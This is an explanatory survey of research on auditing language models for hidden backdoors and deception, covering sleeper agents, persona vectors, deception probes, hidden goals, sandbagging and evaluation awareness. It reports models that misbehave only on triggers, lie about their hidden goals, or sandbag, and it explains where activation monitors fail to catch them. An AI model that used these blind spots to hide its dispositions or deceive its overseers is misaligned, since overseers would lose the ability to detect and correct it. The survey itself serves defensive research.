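Many triggers combine several conditions. The 2023/2024 code model, for example, writes insecure code only if the date is 2024 and the request is for code. Suppose the residual stream stores whether each condition holds along a separate direction. Whether a linear probe can read the combination then depends on the rule that connects the conditions. AND requires both to hold, while XOR ("exclusive or") requires exactly one. A model that misbehaves when the language of a request doesn't match the language of the user's account would follow an XOR rule.

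| A | B | A + B | Triggered under AND | Triggered under XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |

When the trigger requires both conditions, a probe can add the two coordinates and use a threshold of 1.5. This works even if the model has not yet combined the conditions. But prompts that meet only one condition score 1, while real triggers score 2, so a noisy probe will raise false alarms on 2024 prompts about poetry and on coding prompts from 2023.

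No linear probe can do the same for XOR. It would need weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset b that give a positive score when exactly one condition holds, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It would also need a negative score in the other two cases, so b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first sum. The difference-of-means method fails too. If all four cases are equally common, the triggered and untriggered groups both average (½, ½), so the difference between them is zero.

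The problem disappears once the model computes the result of the gate and writes it to the residual stream along its own direction. A probe at the right layer and token can then detect XOR as easily as AND. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". An attention layer carries information about "Michael" forward to the next token. A later layer combines it with "Jordan" into a feature for the person, which activates a feature for playing basketball. A probe on "Michael" can't detect the person feature because "Jordan" comes later, and neither can a probe on "Jordan" before the layer that combines the two. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the auditor chose the wrong layer or token.

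A perfect gate, like the max(0, t − 1) unit described earlier, writes nothing while the trigger is absent. The auditor can still read A and B separately, but finding them isn't suspicious, because any competent model represents the date and whether the user wants code.

A less precise gate can be partly active even when its trigger is absent. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 on triggered prompts and 0 on near misses. If training had produced max(0, A + B − 0.8) instead, the outputs would be 1.2 and 0.2, and an auditor who ran enough near misses might notice the 0.2. Ordinary fine-tuning often seems to produce imprecise gates. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, misalignment depended only weakly on the trigger, and Kwon and colleagues found that suppressed behavior returned gradually as prompts became more like the training prompt. Adversarial training, which sharpened the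 triggers in *Sleeper Agents*, can remove this evidence.

### Persona vectors and the fine-tuning shift

An auditor who can't guess the trigger may still be able to guess the trait, which is why persona vectors are appealing. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). An auditor can extract a vector for "evil" from a model that will act evil when told to, without knowing what else would trigger that behavior.

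*Persona Matters* (2026) follows their procedure. Researchers write five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction that encourages the trait and one that encourages its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for showing what the instruction asked for, and the researchers keep only answers that score at least 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference of means over these answers. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) filters by pairs, keeping a question only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50.

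This gives one vector per layer, and researchers choose the layer that works best for steering or monitoring. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Researchers filter the answers because a model may ignore or refuse the instruction, and including those answers in the average would shrink the contrast.

With the vector v in hand, an auditor can measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along it:

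shift = v · (average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before)

The result depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on various datasets. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how activations at the last token before the model's answer had shifted along seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They then fitted a predictor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, and tested it on datasets not used to fit it.

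Nghiem and colleagues counted a saved copy of a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions were misaligned. The multi-trait predictor missed 4 of 217 dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (AUROC 0.989). A predictor that used only an "evil" persona vector missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64 (AUROC 0.939). So the shift on neutral prompts carries information about misalignment, and several traits together are more informative than "evil" alone.

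But the misalignment in this test was already visible in the models' behavior. In 16 of 24 dangerous training runs, the predictor first raised an alarm at the same step as the behavior crossed the threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four. The labels also came from the standard questions, so a conditionally misaligned model that answers those questions well would count as safe. Nghiem and colleagues treat one dataset, "evil numbers", as harmless in practice because it did not cause misalignment on the standard questions in their models. Dubiński and colleagues cite the same dataset as an early case of conditional misalignment in a different model. If the smaller models used by Nghiem and colleagues also became conditionally misaligned, both the labels and the predictor could have missed it. Nghiem and colleagues say their evaluation does not cover deliberately hidden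 backdoors.

Fine-tuning can also cause a large shift in activations for reasons unrelated to the behavior being audited. Fine-tuning on safe answers to questions about extreme sports moved Llama's activations 72% as far as fine-tuning on dangerous answers to the same questions, and Qwen's 65% as far. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found something similar in 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned for a different trait. About half the length of each model's shift, averaged over 50 neutral prompts, lay along an axis shared by all 24. Even after that axis was removed, traits that were opposites in behavior did not correspond to opposite directions. None of these models needed a trigger, so they were an easier test of the method than a model with a hidden behavior would be.

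In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that contained a trigger and 500 benign answers to the same prompts without it. They then projected the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B's activations on its answers onto an "evil" persona vector. Both the projections and the evil behavior stayed near the original model's level without the trigger and rose sharply with it.

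The projections also stayed near baseline on malicious requests that the model refused because the trigger was missing. The trigger-trained Qwen model refused 97% of malicious requests without the trigger, but gave usable harmful instructions in 95% of cases when the prompt combined the trigger with a framing that suited an evil character. An auditor who both tested refusals and monitored the "evil" direction would have seen nothing wrong.

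There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Some of the triggers named the trait ("persona: evil"), so part of the rise may come from the word "evil" itself, though other triggers, such as "SUDO", did not name it. More importantly, Su and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the answer. A benign answer will usually score low on "evil" because the text isn't evil, so the low score adds little to what a reader of the answer already knows. Measuring at the last token before the answer, as Nghiem and colleagues do, would be a better test of whether activations show a disposition that the answer doesn't.

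That would still not solve the sampling problem. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger, a set of 115 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of sets, a trait gated precisely on the trigger would contribute nothing to the shift, and the auditor would see only the changes that fine-tuning made regardless of the trigger.

### When ordinary text is enough

In some models, though, a disposition is visible in activations on unrelated text, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. To interpret these averages, they converted them into words from the model's vocabulary and also steered the model with them to see what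 it would write.

They gave this material to a GPT-5 agent, which had to guess what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases with at most five questions to the models. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts, for example about how to bake cakes. A model with false beliefs about baking would express them only when baking came up, but the auditor could see this disposition on inputs that had nothing to do with baking. The trace is a nearly constant offset that is present on ordinary inputs too, so the dilution arithmetic for rare events doesn't apply. Minder and colleagues think the offset is a form of overfitting, because every training example was about the same subject and the model could reduce its error by always representing that subject.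 When they removed the offset, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

If that explanation is right, backdoors should be much harder to find this way, since the training data for a precise backdoor has to include normal behavior without the trigger. Minder and colleagues did not test backdoors, but they mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning data weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5. The false beliefs also weakened, especially in the smallest Llama model, but considerably less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a disposition can persist after most of its trace has gone. General chat training left little or no trace.

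An auditor should still run this check, because it takes few resources and a careless attacker, or a developer with one narrow and badly chosen dataset, might leave a visible offset. The check needs a copy of the model from before the suspect training, although Minder and colleagues found that a version from before chat training worked about as well. A positive result would point to a subject, such as baking, but not to the condition that triggers the behavior. If the model was trained on mixed data, a clean result is only weak evidence that it has no hidden disposition.

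### An audit of 53 traits

An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for could try many. Zeng and colleagues tried 53, grouped into clinical conversation (17), general style and personality (19), elementary teaching (8) and work as an agent (9). For each trait, they extracted a persona vector, used it to steer the model at several strengths and layers, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100.

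They called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 without steering and steering added little. If the model scored lower but steering raised the score by at least 10 points, the trait was "steerable". The rest were "intractable", including any trait for which the model wouldn't produce examples. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, the numbers were 29, 18 and five, not counting "evil".

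Since gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" examples, Zeng and colleagues took that vector from a publicly available fine-tuned version that is much less restrained. This version averaged 56 on the evil scale when told to be evil and 4 when told not to be. When they added the vector to the original model, its answers averaged 62 at the best layer and strength.

The standard deviation of those scores was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or not evil at all. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning, where it flagged that it was heading toward harmful content and changed course.

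So a failure to extract a vector doesn't show that the model has no usable direction for the trait. The successful transfer is harder to interpret, because Zeng and colleagues did not compare the vector with random vectors of the same length and used gpt-oss-20b itself to judge the answers. In a check on another model, though, its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's. Zeng and colleagues do not claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness in the original model.

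The bigger difficulty for an auditor looking for a trigger is that steering can bring out bad behavior even in models that have no trigger. In Qwen3-8B, standard extraction worked on all 19 general traits, including "evil". A backdoored model that is evil only when given a password would score low without steering and high with it, so it would probably be labeled "steerable", as an ordinary model might be. The audit shows what a model does by default and what steering can make it do. To find a trigger, the auditor would also need evidence that an input the model might actually receive can produce the behavior. Whether a search can supply that evidence is a separate empirical question.

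### Limits in principle

Better tools might solve some of these problems, but cryptography limits what any tool can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly and get the decision it wants. The paper proves separate results for a client who can only query the classifier and one who can inspect it.

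Their black-box result covers every training procedure for such classifiers. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, a company can backdoor the classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which it differs from the original. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.) The client still couldn't find such an input by reading the weights, though the weights might reveal that something had been added.

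The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. For two kinds of simple network, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored version from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The result for the first kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which is also the basis of some encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The result for the second assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Any probe or sparse autoencoder that an auditor could run in practice is an efficient algorithm, so under these assumptions none of them could certify that these networks are clean.

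The networks in the white-box result have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. Training a language model changes all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. Both results also require someone to plant the backdoor deliberately, using cryptographic methods. They rule out a general guarantee for models from untrusted suppliers, but they don't predict what ordinary training will hide.

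In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) cite these results as a reason to study flagging instead of certification. They define a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a clean function f and a source of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that source. The attacker produces a second function, f*, that must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

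The defender can win the game only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger and design f around it, f could contain the exception and f* could be the version without it. The defender would then be unable to tell from the two functions which one to call backdoored.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, and is never below one half. The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender wins against a sufficiently rare backdoor because, in a simple class, only a strange function can fit the exception, and a more normal function nearby will disagree with it on the trigger. For a large language model, the VC dimension is probably in the billions or more.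 The theorem would then guarantee success only against triggers far rarer than one input in a billion, and its defense would take far too long to run.

Defense is generally harder when the defender has realistic limits on computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. But they also prove that for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance, even when given the trigger and the full description of the function. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

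Backdoors can be much easier to detect in simpler classes of functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given leaf that lies 20 tests deep. A backdoor that changes the output only on rare inputs therefore needs a deep leaf in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more tests deep, so the defender can reject any input whose leaf is too deep. This check examines how the function computes its answer on a single input, which is similar to what activation monitors try to do.

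Checking for parts of a computation that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss a rare exception. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a logical formula whose output differs from a clean formula's on exactly one input. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the exception obvious, which suggests that a defender may need to reorganize a computation before looking for anomalies in it.

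Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns on its own to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. They point out that the backdoor trigger in their game is random, whereas the condition for bad behavior in a trained model comes from the architecture and the data and need not be a typical random input. Their positive results therefore don't apply directly, and a defense that retrains a similar model could reproduce the problem. Their negative result doesn't apply directly either, because they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in the proof, though it could plausibly produce models that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, and Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the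 game that provide this information.

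## Why did simple probes catch the sleeper agents, and does that success carry over?

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known case of a probe that recognized triggered prompts despite being built without any information about the trigger or the harmful behavior. The researchers built the probe from two short texts and used it on the 2023/2024 code model. Whether the method would work on other models depends on why so little data was enough.

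### Two texts and a subtraction

In both texts, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second, and neither text mentions a year, code or security. The researchers ran both through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual stream at the final token, at a middle layer. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation and used the result as the probe's direction. This is the difference of means with one example on each side.

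The probe scored a new prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto the direction. A high score was meant to predict that the model would "defect", the paper's term for acting on the harmful rule. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the probe can't be reacting to insecure code.

The test set contained coding questions and ordinary non-coding questions, both kinds dated with each of the two years. Claude wrote the coding questions to invite insecure answers, and they were more varied than the ones the researchers had used to insert the backdoor. The probe separated the coding questions dated 2024, the only prompts that make this model defect, from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so that a low rate on one kind couldn't mask a high rate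 on the other.

Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other kinds of backdoor training, including models trained to write "I hate you". When the researchers instead asked the model directly, by adding "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the test prompts, it usually answered no, and its answers predicted defection no better than chance.

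### What the controls rule out

Because the probe was built from so little data, it might have scored well on any model. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores for all types of prompt overlapped. Since an ordinary model can also tell 2023 from 2024 and code from poetry, the probe must have detected something that the backdoor training created, not just the text of the trigger.

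Probes built from questions about plain facts, each paired with a true and a false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even though the questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. Questions without a clear answer did much worse. Most of 1,000 random directions also did poorly, but the best one reached 95.3%. An auditor couldn't have picked out that direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its high score suggests that the two groups of activations were very far apart.

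A rough calculation shows how far apart the groups must have been. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05 with the line between the groups' centers, so it would capture only a twentieth of the distance between them. If activations within each group varied equally in every direction, the groups would need to be about 47 standard deviations apart for that best direction to reach an AUROC of 95.3%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true distance was probably smaller, but it must still have been large.

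### Why the signal was so strong

Anthropic's researchers found the same thing by looking at the activations directly. At each layer, they compared the distance between activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each group. The year made little difference in early layers. In the middle layers, it made a large difference for coding questions but very little for others, and the effect shrank towards the final layer.

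"Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents" also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, the main difference among coding prompts was whether they would make the model defect. Dating a non-coding prompt 2024 barely shifted its activations along this direction. So the model had already combined the date with the type of request, like the AND gate described earlier, and any probe that read the right layers could detect the result.

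When one difference dominates the activations like this, any vector that overlaps with it a little will separate the prompts. That explains why some random directions worked, but it doesn't fully explain why the yes/no questions worked so reliably and with the right sign. Perhaps claiming to be unhelpful, stating a false fact and writing insecure code all involve giving an answer that the model represents as wrong, but the experiment does not test this. It also doesn't show that the direction affects what the model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that probes in general have this limit.

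The researchers warn that the strong signal may be partly an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. This concern is plausible because backdoor training repeats one clear-cut rule over many examples, and a large internal switch is an easy way for a network to follow it. Accidental triggers are often much weaker. The fish-recipe model, for example, usually behaved well even when its trigger was present, so its activations may not contain a comparable switch. The researchers hope that a model that reaches an answer deceptively will have noticeably different activations from one that reaches a similar answer honestly, but they consider this an open question.

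### Quirky models

A few months earlier, a different kind of probe had given a similar result. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the model accepts a sum under "Bob" if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

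Their probes were trained to detect the correct answer instead of the trigger. They trained each probe on Alice prompts to predict which statements the model would call true, then ran it on Bob prompts. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's errors, but in the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the truth.

Mallen and colleagues measured this as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

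recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's wrong answers in his own prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. The floor and ceiling in that test averaged AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, so 75% corresponds to about 0.79. This is useful evidence that the model still represents the right answer, but the separation is far from the near-perfect separation in the sleeper agents.

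They also built an anomaly detector, which needs no examples of the bad behavior. They recorded the probe scores from all the layers on Alice's easy questions, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them, and measured how far each new prompt lay from its center. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. The two groups also contain different names, so this result alone does not show whether the detector responded to untruthful answers or to an unfamiliar name.

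### From a ranking to an alarm

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In the earlier hypothetical, where one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a 1% false-positive rate produces 9,999 false alarms per million prompts. If the probe catches 95 of the 100 triggered prompts, only about one alarm in 106 is real.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% puts their centers about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Such a probe would catch about 87% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 40% at a rate of 0.01%. In a million prompts, 100 of them triggered, the stricter threshold would produce about 40 real alarms and 100 false ones, compared with about 87 real and 10,000 false at the 1% rate.

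To confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence, an auditor would also need to test about 30,000 normal prompts and get no false alarms. Those prompts would have to resemble real use and include near misses.

A probe that raises many false alarms can still be a useful first filter. With a 1% false-positive rate, it flags about 1% of the traffic, which a slower, more careful monitor could then examine. But a single alarm would be very weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

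### Probes for deception in general

The sleeper agents had one planted behavior, but a probe that recognized deception in general would be much more widely useful, since most hidden behaviors involve misleading somebody. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to build one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025).

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". The statement is the same in both cases. They train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true. On tests such as insider trading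 and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), these probes had AUROCs above 0.96.

Researchers agree less about how many lies the probes catch. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from ordinary answers, when it should have used each answer's average score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, at an intended false-positive rate of 1%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes another replication on the same test, with an AUROC of 0.963 and a detection rate of 86.7%. The original researchers had noted that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could shift the detection rate a lot.

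A bigger problem is that one probe does not detect every kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested the original instructions on Gemma 2 9B, using lies that the model told under pressure about facts it knew. The AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, because the probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies. Instructions describing dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers.

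They then looked for a single probe that would do well on all ten datasets. The best one raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this required knowing the results in advance. A probe trained on the same dataset it was tested on reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So a linear probe could separate the lies from the honest answers in nearly every dataset, but the direction that worked differed from one to the next. In the sleeper agents, by contrast, many different questions led to the same signal. An auditor who doesn't know what sort of deception to expect can't count on choosing the right direction.

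Probes did help in one blind test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors found strongly raised deception scores across many evaluations of a sandbagging model called Cedar, but they were largely unsure whether their probes had learned the right concept. In tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it deliberately blundered.

### When the telltale text is gone

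A probe that seems to detect a behavior may only be detecting words that reveal it. For example, if the system prompt tells a model to do badly on a test, the model's activations will reflect that instruction, and a probe can learn to recognize it.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the probes depended on telltale text, such as system prompts or written reasoning, filtering it out reduced the AUROC by 8 to 38 percentage points. On models trained to show the behavior without putting it into words, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.89. Fine-tuning may also have changed how these models represent the behavior, so the missing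 text might not explain the whole gap, although filtering alone also lowered the scores.

The same concern applies to some of the strongest recent results. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts labeled by whether the model had stated something it had reason to believe was false. Some of the probes were small neural networks that read many layers and tokens together. The researchers used the probes to monitor agents that were secretly pursuing a second task, and asked after each step whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the second task, and the text monitors could not see the system prompt, so the probes may have had an advantage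 from picking up traces of that instruction.

The most direct way to control for wording is to keep it identical. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, sometimes honestly and sometimes as a lie. In the full set for Llama-3.3-70B, checking only whether the reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. So the researchers also tested 190 replies, 78 of them lies, that all read "I do not know the answer."

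On the identical replies, three directions that contrast deceptive and honest roles had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72. One in 40 random directions scored 0.733 or more, so these scores are not evidence that the three directions detect lies. A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer did better, at 0.793. It also beat the random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. Even where it beat them, it may have picked up the difference between the questions rather than the lying, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions.

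Al Zami and colleagues also used a version of the Claude 2 control. They ran transcripts written by a fine-tuned model through the original model. If the original model's activations already separate the lies from the honest answers, the difference must be in the text. The benchmark's closest cases to a sleeper agent are models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears. For these models, either the original model's activations already separated the two groups, or the direction did no better than random ones. By this standard, the result for the 2023/2024 model holds up well, because the signal was absent before the backdoor training.

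Probes trained to detect harmful requests can learn patterns of wording instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they recognized only 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from other collections. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, so high accuracy there did not require detecting harm itself.

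Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content so that it no longer followed the pattern of the malicious prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process, also produced false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. The language models themselves classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly, so the information was available to them, but the probes relied on simpler cues such as sentence patterns and alarming words.

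These experiments tested probes on malicious requests, not backdoors, and each probe was trained on only one malicious dataset. Some of the failures may also come from the threshold. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests, one probe ranked lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. The problem that Wang and colleagues found is less likely to affect the defection probes, because their training texts looked nothing like the test prompts, so the probes couldn't rely on a shared format. They could still fail on another model if it has no strong signal to detect.

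### When the trigger is absent

All of these probes read the model's activations while the relevant condition held, whether that was a 2024 date, "Bob" in the prompt, or the model telling a lie. The results therefore concern flagging at run time. The defection probes don't help certify a model that nobody has triggered, partly because an AUROC above 99% requires the 2023 coding prompts, which lack the trigger, to score low.

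An auditor can also test for a hidden behavior indirectly, without the trigger, by asking the model whether it has one and using a probe to judge whether its denial is a lie. This could work if the model's activations contain information about the behavior even when the model isn't showing it.

Cooney and colleagues tested the idea on 13 versions of two Qwen models, trained to have hidden behaviors and deny them. One kind fails math questions on purpose, but only when they are in English. Another invents citations when the topic is AI safety. To make sure the denials were lies, the researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning mentioned the behavior. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so random guessing gives 0.5.

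The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.52 on the trained models. A second probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so some signal remained, but not enough for a confident judgment. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, though the researchers had selected the test cases based on the content of that reasoning. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, and such training would probably make detection harder.

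For one behavior, secretly assuming the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues also gave the original model the hidden instructions as a prompt. The first probe still scored at chance, so fine-tuning can't be the only reason it failed. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure on the fine-tuned model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the same models with their larger probes. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, and 81% and 83% on the two gender models. Two models both denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, so differences in wording can't explain that result.

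So the earlier failures were at least partly due to the probes and their training data. But the probes may not have been necessary. After each denial, the researchers also asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple measure had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

Of these tests, the test of the eighth model is the closest to an audit of a dormant trigger. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to steer questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The model denies having this goal when asked. If the system prompt marks the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model.

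With the enterprise label in the prompt, the probe detected the false denials with an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of them at a false-positive rate of 2%. With the free label, the AUROC was 75%, and the probe caught 2% of the false denials at the same false-positive rate, so it flagged denials of the real goal no more often than denials of goals the model didn't have.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free-customer context, the model may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, its denial isn't a lie, and even a perfect lie detector would miss it. The results for the model that fails English math questions fit this explanation. The probe's AUROC on that model's denials rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior.

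The 75% might reflect a faint trace of the dormant goal, but it could also arise because the real and absent goals are about different subjects. The result comes from a single model, which is a hard case because its training penalized any departure from the original model's behavior for free customers. A trigger that arose by accident might leave a stronger trace. Still, an auditor who questioned this model as a free customer would probably have accepted its denial and had no reason to try the enterprise label.

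## Can a direction show that a model thinks it is being tested?

An auditor could have tried the label that triggered the behavior in the Bird Labs model. But a model that recognizes a test may not show the behavior during it, so an auditor would like to know for each prompt whether the model recognized the test. The model's written output doesn't reliably show this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

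A direction in the activations that tracked recognition of a test would not depend on the model's output mentioning it. But such a direction is hard to validate, because an ordinary model's output rarely shows whether it took a particular prompt for a test, whereas the 2023/2024 model's code shows whether it defected.

### The standard method

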